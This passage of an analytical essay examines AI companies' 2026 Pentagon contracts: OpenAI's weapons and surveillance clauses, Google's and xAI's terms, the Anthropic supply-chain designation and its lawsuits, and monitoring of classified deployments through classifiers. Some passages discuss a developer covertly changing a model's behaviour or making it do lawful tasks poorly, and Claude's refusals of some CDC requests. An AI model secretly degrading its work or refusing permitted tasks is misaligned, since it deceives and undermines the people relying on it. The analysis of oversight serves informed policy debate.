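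The word "requires" weakens the limit most, because the clause applies only where some other rule requires human control. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 sets a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," which a commander can meet when launching the weapon. So a Pentagon lawyer could argue that current policy never "requires human control" over a weapon's choice of target, and that the limit therefore forbids nothing at present.

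That reading is open to challenge, because American courts ordinarily prefer an interpretation that gives each part of a contract some effect. OpenAI could argue that the parties must have meant the limit to cover something, and that "human control" was loose shorthand for the directive's standard of human judgment. The limit would then give OpenAI a contractual right to something Pentagon policy already required. That right would be worth having, since a company normally has no claim when the military breaks a directive, but it would still be much less than the red line OpenAI announced.

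The Pentagon can also change its policy. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, reads the clause as allowing all lawful purposes and adding only one real requirement, that the Pentagon follow policies it can change whenever it wants. The January memo set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the sources of delay. The memo didn't mention Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the rules in OpenAI's clause.

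The weapons paragraph also bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions only if the same laws and policies "require approval by a human decisionmaker." If no authority requires a person's approval for a decision, the clause lets the model make it, however high the stakes. The last sentence states that the January 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous testing in realistic conditions before deployment. This testing checks whether a weapon works, so a fully autonomous weapon could pass.

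An OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, called everything after the permission "window dressing." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told Howard and Versweyveld that this was the right interpretation. OpenAI disagrees. It says a combination of the contract, existing law, its safety stack, its cloud-only deployment and its own staff makes it confident that the Pentagon can't use its models to power autonomous weapons. If the wording after the permission adds little, that assurance depends mostly on the technical measures.

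### "Intentionally": the surveillance amendment

The surveillance terms OpenAI first published had a similar weakness. Under them, the Pentagon would handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and would not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant, and according to whom. A program under even a weak legal constraint might be allowed.

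Data brokers were the obvious gap, because an agency that buys phone-location records may not need the warrant it would need to demand them from a phone company. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, as conceding that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets." Mulligan maintained that the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance, but did not respond when asked where it said so.

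On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that addressed this. It forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans and records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including through commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

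The amendment is an improvement because its second sentence describes the forbidden conduct itself and names purchased data, which the law largely leaves open. That sentence looks much more like a use prohibition than the weapons clause does. But the amendment still begins with "consistent with applicable laws," which the Pentagon could cite to argue that the parties meant to forbid only unlawful surveillance. The second sentence makes that argument harder because it mentions buying data, which is often lawful.

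The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon considers incidental. Suppose an analyst is looking for a foreign agent's contacts and asks the model to search a purchased database of locations for two million phones, most of them belonging to Americans. The model works out who met whom, and its answer includes 40 Americans who had nothing to do with the agent. The analyst intended to search the data but did not set out to watch those 40 people, so the Pentagon could call what it learned about them incidental. Warren (2026) raised this objection in a March letter, quoting a warning in The Atlantic that the two words leave "substantial leeway" for incidental collection.

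There is a reasonable case for including a word like "intentionally." Foreign intelligence files often contain Americans' names, and without some test of purpose an analyst could break the contract by opening one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act similarly forbids agencies from intentionally targeting Americans, but agencies using it still collect Americans' messages to foreign targets. Those programs have rules on what analysts may keep and search afterward. The published amendment has no such rules, so it doesn't settle whether the analyst may keep the 40 names or ask the model a follow-up question about one of them.

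### Does the contract freeze the rules?

A limit that depends on Pentagon policy can change when the policy does. OpenAI claimed in its FAQ that its contract guards against this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today," so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if the rules change. When someone on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Mulligan answered that OpenAI intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed."

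Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published words don't achieve this. No date is attached to "applicable law," "lawful purposes" or the phrase about policy that requires human control. The only date is in the sentence on testing, and they read that sentence as a description of the directive, not a promise to keep following it.

Howard and Versweyveld then argue that, unless a contract says otherwise, American law judges lawfulness at the time of performance. Their main older example is *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley*, a 1911 Supreme Court case. The railroad had given the Mottleys free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim, but stopped honoring them after Congress banned free passes in 1906. Howard and Versweyveld say the Court held that the new law made the old promise unenforceable.

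Howard and Versweyveld's closest parallel is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis, regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones. Congress later abolished that treatment. The institutions' contracts required them to comply with applicable statutes and regulations, much as OpenAI's contract refers to "applicable law." Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as holding that this requirement covered the law as it changed, and that the government keeps its power to legislate after signing a contract.

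Parties who want a contract to follow the law as it stood at signing can add a "freezing clause," which appears mainly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld argue that these clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law on the day of signing. OpenAI's published text has no freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government anyway, since the government is generally not liable when its public and general acts interfere with its own contracts.

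Their argument from the wording is stronger than their argument from the cases. *Mottley* concerned a promise that a new law had made illegal to keep. OpenAI is worried about the opposite, that the Pentagon will loosen its rules. If the Pentagon dropped its testing requirement, it could still lawfully test every weapon, so an old promise to do so would not conflict with the new policy. All use prohibitions work this way, because they bar a customer from doing things the law allows. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have copied the 2023 standards into the contract as promises, and *Mottley* would not have prevented it.

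*Winstar* also helps OpenAI somewhat. The government was free to change the law, but the Court held it liable for breaking its contracts, and Howard and Versweyveld accept that a change of law can leave the government owing damages. Money would be a poor remedy for OpenAI, which wants to prevent certain uses, but the prospect of having to pay damages gives the government some reason to keep its promise.

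OpenAI's best evidence in the text is that the contract specifies the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. The parties had little reason to include the date if they wanted the contract to follow each new version, and "must undergo" sounds like an obligation. This supports reading the testing rule as one that stays the same even if the directive changes. It is much weaker support for reading the limit on directing weapons that way, because that limit refers to "Department policy" with no date.

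Mulligan's answer is weaker evidence because it describes what one party intended. Courts give weight to a meaning that both parties shared when they signed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly endorsed the claim about frozen rules. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Pentagon shared the company's interpretation, but he was talking about the analysis of bulk data. The contract may also include terms that nobody outside has read. Howard and Versweyveld allow for an unpublished freezing clause, though they would be surprised if OpenAI had left out its best evidence. In the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, the government completely redacted the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment.

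Even if OpenAI fully succeeded in freezing the January 2023 directive, this would achieve less than its FAQ suggests. It would protect the company against a looser future policy, but not against the autonomous weapons that the current directive already permits.

The update President Trump ordered in June could turn this into a practical dispute. If the new directive drops a requirement, the Pentagon and OpenAI will have to decide which version binds them. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would be justified only if its reading of the disputed words were right. The contract's wording may also have changed. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms as of May 1 were still those of February 28.

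### Two uses under three wordings

The table compares how a flat ban ("the customer will not use the model in fully autonomous weapons"), OpenAI's published clause, and a bare any-lawful-use clause apply to two hypothetical operations. In the first, a model ranks 300 targets and an officer approves the list. In the second, enemy jamming cuts a drone's radio link, and a model on board picks a target and attacks it.

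| Use | Flat ban | OpenAI's clause | Any lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks 300 targets, officer approves the list | Allowed, unless the approval is too empty to count | Allowed, unless the model has in effect taken over a decision that policy reserves for a person | Allowed if the strikes are lawful |
| Drone picks its target after losing its link | Forbidden, if "fully autonomous" includes a backup mode | Allowed unless law or policy "requires human control" at that moment | Allowed if the attack is lawful |

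All three wordings probably allow the target list. The officer's approval keeps the system from being fully autonomous, and a model that ranks targets is not independently directing a weapon. But none defines approval, so the officer could study each target for ten minutes, which would take 50 hours, or approve all 300 with one click. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule" to stop operators of AI weapons from becoming rubber stamps. If the rule applied separately to each target, the officer could finish the list in 25 minutes.

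Even the any-lawful-use clause alone sets some limit here. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, so if an officer approved the list without reading it, the strikes might be unlawful and the Pentagon might also be in breach of contract. But to prove a breach, the company would have to prove a violation of the law of war, probably without seeing the evidence.

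CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A ban using this broader definition could apply to targeting software with no missile attached, but it would not settle whether the officer's approval was enough to keep the software from being fully autonomous.

The choice of wording matters most for the drone. Under the Pentagon's own definition it is an autonomous weapon, so a flat ban that adopted this definition would forbid the use. If the ban didn't define the term, the Pentagon could say that a drone which normally has an operator is not "fully" autonomous, and that the ban covers only weapons designed to work alone. To prevent this, a careful drafter would add the words "in any mode" to the ban.

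Under OpenAI's clause, the model in this example is clearly directing the weapon, and it is hard to deny that it acts independently after the link fails. Whether the clause forbids this therefore depends on the word "requires." If the three senior officials have approved the drone for this use, Pentagon policy permits it to choose a target alone, so the clause does not forbid it. If they haven't, fielding the drone breaks a rule that requires a review, which is not quite the same as requiring human control. OpenAI could argue that fielding it without approval breaks the contract anyway, but the published wording does not clearly support that.

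OpenAI says this situation can't arise under its contract, because it supplies the model only through the cloud and a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That may well be true of this drone, since a drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a data center. But the cloud-only deployment is what prevents the use. If a later agreement kept the same clause but allowed OpenAI's models on drones, the clause alone might not prevent it.

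If an operator had instead chosen a particular truck before the jamming began, and the drone carried on toward it, the drone would be semi-autonomous under Pentagon policy. All three wordings would then allow the attack, subject to the law of war.

A ban would also make the drone more vulnerable to jamming. Enemies jam radio links because drones depend on them. If the contract forbids a drone to choose targets on its own, jamming can defeat it even in a stretch of sea where the only ships are enemy warships. An any-lawful-use clause lets a commander treat that case differently from a drone over a town. A company that prefers a flat ban has to accept losing some defensible uses to get a rule that does not depend on the customer's judgment.

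### What the public knows about Google's and xAI's terms

Neither Google nor xAI has published its clause for classified work. A defense official confirmed to Axios in February that xAI had signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems, and Axios reported that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Whether xAI's contract also limits use for weapons or surveillance is not public.

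In April, The Information reported that Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose," citing one person familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the report, but a separate source confirmed to Axios that the agreement allows "all lawful use."

The Information reports that the parties agree the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control." The agreement also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making," and Google must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

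If the report is accurate, Google's sentence covers more uses than OpenAI's but commits the Pentagon less firmly. Because it mentions target selection, it could cover the list of 300 targets, which OpenAI's clause probably doesn't. Compliance would then depend on whether the officer's approval was "appropriate." The sentence also seems to cover the jammed drone, which has no human oversight once its link fails, unless the limits set at launch count as oversight. But Google's "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "will not," and the Pentagon could call it a shared expectation. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

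The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" is also ambiguous, because it might apply only to autonomous weapons or to mass surveillance too. If it applies to both, the sentence would not rule out mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it properly. Google's public statement to Axios has almost the same construction and doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

Google can still refuse work by not bidding for it. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the company withdrew from the drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. That withdrawal doesn't restrict what the Pentagon does with the models Google has already agreed to supply.

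The contract documents released so far are incomplete. The Intercept found no oversight section in those for Google or xAI, but the government had not yet produced their classified-network agreements, where such a section would most likely be. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Warren, the Pentagon disclosed little about the terms beyond permission for "lawful operational use." Her July letter asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether they were identical.

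## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop its conditions?

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved its classified work from Claude to competitors' models. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California and losing in Washington, D.C. As of early December 2026, Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon work, though the D.C. court may rehear the case.

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the California lawsuit, in which the government had to file its own records. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the events in detail. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims, but she wrote that neither side disputed the facts below except where noted.

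### From accepted terms to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare."

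The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the CDAO awarded the company up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January order to put any-lawful-use clauses into AI contracts came during these talks.

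The disagreement also became public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

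Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

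Civilian agencies acted within days. The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its formal justification afterward. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed a formal designation of Anthropic as a security risk on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei what appears to be new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If Michael meant it, the two sides were still near a deal after the designation. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by September 1.

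### The Pentagon's case

Michael's memo argues that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto." A commander has to know before an operation whether the tools will work and whether the unit may use them, but people disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous." If an analyst tracing a planned attack needed to search a large set of Americans' phone records, and the law permitted it, someone would still have to decide whether the search counted as mass surveillance under Anthropic's terms. They would perhaps have little time to decide, and Anthropic might disagree with them.

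Exceptions could make this worse, because a commander can plan around a flat ban much more easily than around an exception that requires a phone call, even though the exception is more flexible. Michael said in a declaration to the court that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

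Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Neither incident is strong evidence. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Michael identified no attempt to interfere with it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

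The Pentagon's better technical argument is about future models. Developers replace their models often, and nobody can fully inspect how one works. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behavior to fit its own moral and policy judgments. Even without bad faith, a company that trains its model to be wary of surveillance might produce one that does lawful surveillance tasks poorly, and testers might not notice. Anthropic had said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded," so the Pentagon had some reason to ask how well its models would perform such tasks.

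But the same worry applies to every developer, since they all choose what their models should refuse. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular.

The Pentagon's case also rests on Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces do. That objection applies even to a supplier nobody suspects of sabotage.

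### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different arguments for its two prohibitions. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude isn't reliable enough. Language models sometimes misjudge situations or act in ways their developers didn't intend, and the risk grows when they have little supervision. In a weapon, such an error could kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

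The Pentagon can answer that it tests models itself and that Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the developer should share what it knows and let officials decide. A ban adds protection only if the tests would miss failures that the developer expects, or if officials would field the weapon despite those failures. Both are plausible with a technology this new, especially since Hegseth ranked delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment in his January strategy.

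On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that the law is out of date. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance," and that lawmakers had not anticipated the change. For instance, an agency may lawfully buy the location records of millions of people, but a few dozen analysts can follow only a small number of them. A model could search all the records and work out where each person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Each step might be lawful, but a shortage of analysts would no longer protect most people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

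Anthropic declined to supply the tool, but it did not try to stop the government from doing these things by other means. The objection that Congress should fix an outdated law, and that a company has no mandate to do so by contract, therefore overstates Anthropic's position.

The case against using Claude in autonomous weapons weakens as models become more reliable, so Anthropic could one day drop that prohibition without changing its principles. But unless the law changes, the case against using Claude for surveillance gets stronger as models improve.

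Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. In the February 26 statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is a good answer to the charge of a veto, since a customer who can leave can escape the supplier's terms. It is a less complete answer when the customer's classified systems already depend on the product, and leaving took the Pentagon more than six months.

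### What the California court decided

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation while the case continued. The final ruling on August 27 favored Anthropic on three main grounds.

The first was free speech. The government may not punish a company for speaking on a matter of public concern, and Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance." Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and nothing in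 the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks became public.

This part of the ruling is the most open to dispute. Anthropic's refusal and its publicity came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects. Hegseth made the threat two days before Amodei's public statement and tied it to the contract term. But Amodei's essay and interview came before the threat, and two officials wrote about "virtue-signaling" and "nut jobs," which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about a contract term.

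Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the accusations or chance to answer them. An answer would have helped, because Anthropic had evidence against the claim in Michael's memo that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. The evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Any new version must replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon must test and approve it first. By the summer, the government had stopped defending the memo's claim.

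The third ground was the law behind the designation, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered. Hegseth declared that no such measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. The Pentagon could, for example, have used its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

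According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin set aside the designation, the ban on contractors and the steps other agencies had taken, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

Neither ruling gave Anthropic a right to sell to the Pentagon. The March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means, and in August Lin wrote that nobody disputed its freedom to choose its AI vendor. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for weapons or whether surveillance law is adequate. The Pentagon can still require an any-lawful-use clause in its contracts. A company that refuses the clause can still lose the work, but under Lin's ruling the Pentagon cannot also punish that company for its public criticism.

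### The designation that survived

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's ruling covered only one of them. Challenges to designations under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
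|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Set it aside on August 27 | Upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |
| What is pending | Government's appeal of the March injunction, still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, apparently undecided in early December |

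In April the D.C. judges sided with the government but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets vital AI during an active conflict. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 and that Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge the reaffirmation.

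Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems, or in those its contractors ran for it, was a national security risk covered by the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the majority's reasoning that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

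The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference in outcome. The 2010 law covers what an "adversary" may do to a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person," so under the 2018 law the Pentagon did not have to portray Anthropic as an enemy. But the disagreement goes beyond the statutes, because Lin found violations of free speech and due process and the D.C. judges found neither in the same dispute.

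On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September decision may not stand.

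The D.C. Circuit never suspended this designation, so it stays in force in the meantime, and contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon contracts. But after Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may buy Claude again, and defense contractors may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal until the D.C. case is resolved. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling as well.

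### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon made agreements with other companies without waiting for the courts. It reached a deal with OpenAI on February 27, the day of Trump's order, and on May 1 it announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Anthropic was not among them.

Michael has argued that having several suppliers is sensible regardless of the dispute. He calls it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model," since the company with the best model can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A single supplier that fell behind would have left troops with inferior tools, even if it had never objected to anything.

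On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The military had switched Maven Smart System, the targeting software that included Claude, to other models months earlier. Michael said that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was one of the main parties to the dispute, so his comparison is not impartial.

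The Pentagon therefore missed the original September 1 deadline by at least nine days. Michael's completion date was a forecast, so it does not show that the last 10% moved on time.

### From one dispute to a general rule

On June 5, two days after the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, President Trump issued NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that also ordered the update to Directive 3000.09. The memorandum prohibits companies from disabling or degrading military AI and sets rules for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. These provisions apply the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic to suppliers in general. Because the termination rule extends to subcontractors, a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator such as Palantir.

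Anthropic's old arrangement fits the rule against disabling a system. On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not switch off or change a deployed model. OpenAI has more control because it can update the safety stack on its cloud-only deployment, and an update could make the model refuse more requests. OpenAI might regard such an update as a safety fix, while an officer whose request no longer worked might say it degraded the system. An agency could require its own approval for each update, but OpenAI's safeguards would then depend on the agency's consent.

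The termination rule is simpler for agencies to use than a supply-chain risk designation, because they only have to argue that a company has repeatedly acted against the policy, not that it might commit sabotage. A company that refused one clause would hardly meet that standard, but one that insisted on the same prohibition in every negotiation might.

Courts could still limit how agencies use this power. Lin cites Supreme Court precedent that extends some free-speech protection to government contractors. Under that precedent, a company might have a case if it lost a contract for criticizing the government, but it would have little basis for one if it lost the contract over its terms. The government has not fully accepted this distinction. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not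 answer yes or no.

### How much leverage did Anthropic have?

Anthropic began with more bargaining power than most suppliers have. Its model was deeply embedded in classified systems, Hegseth admired it, and both Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to replace it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests how much the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude. Lin thought that threat contradicted the claim that Anthropic was a danger. Both can be true, because a supplier can do the most damage to a customer that depends on it. But that risk is a better reason to find a second supplier than to label Anthropic a potential saboteur.

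This leverage did not secure the two conditions, mainly because other companies were ready to take the work. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some power only until the Pentagon could replace it, which took months. Eight companies now have agreements, so the next one to object will probably have leverage for less time.

The Pentagon also made refusal far more expensive than losing a contract. The 2025 award was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," or at least ten times as much. The company prepared this worst-case estimate for a lawsuit, and the March injunction prevented much of the projected loss. Still, over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a civilian contract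 with the Food and Drug Administration.

The D.C. ruling revived some of that pressure. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might do so even where the law allows Claude, because keeping it out of Pentagon work alone takes effort and a mistake could be costly. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

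Anthropic still had some leverage because the government badly wanted its new model, even while officially treating the company as a security risk. In April, Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports that month indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. There is no sign that this brought the Pentagon any closer to accepting the two prohibitions.

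OpenAI's experience suggests that a supplier in 2026 could get the Pentagon to agree to contract wording about weapons and surveillance, as long as most of it stayed close to existing law and policy. In February, Hegseth could tell Anthropic that nobody else was asking for a stricter ban. Getting one would probably have required several leading developers to insist on it at once, so that the Pentagon had no equally good alternative.

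Congress may make refusing less risky for companies. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a defense spending bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If that became law, a company in Anthropic's position could still lose its Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but the company would not risk the designation for refusing.

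## Can an AI company tell whether the military is keeping to the terms?

An AI company mostly cannot tell once its model runs on a classified network. Anthropic has told two courts that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it check. The design OpenAI describes would give it a better view than Anthropic had, but outsiders cannot confirm how that design works in practice.

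The August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what Anthropic can see and control in Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts, and the tool can't block a request. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

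Anthropic made the same point in its D.C. case, where it denied having any visibility into its deployed models or any "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It was responding to the Pentagon's charge that it could sabotage an operation, but if it has no visibility into its models, it also can't detect a breach of its terms.

In June, Bloomberg asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei what part Claude had played in a missile strike that hit an Iranian school on February 28. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he answered, according to The Next Web (2026). He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He seems to have based this on how the system is supposed to work, since Anthropic had no record of what any officer actually did.

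### Cloud-only deployment and the company's filters

OpenAI agreed only to cloud deployment, in which the model stays on servers in a data center and users send it requests over a network. It did not agree to "edge" deployment, in which the model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI says cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by using classifiers, which are programs that read requests and answers and flag or block the forbidden ones.

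A classified cloud is cut off from the public internet, and an alarm about a secret operation is also secret. An OpenAI employee can read it only with a security clearance and the government's agreement that they need to know. OpenAI has not published who receives alarms, how long the system keeps the prompts that triggered them, or what a cleared employee may tell executives who have no clearance. These details matter because Claude Gov also had a monitoring tool, but Anthropic received no information from it.

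The filters may also have been unfinished when OpenAI signed. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI was relying partly on technical systems it "plans to build."

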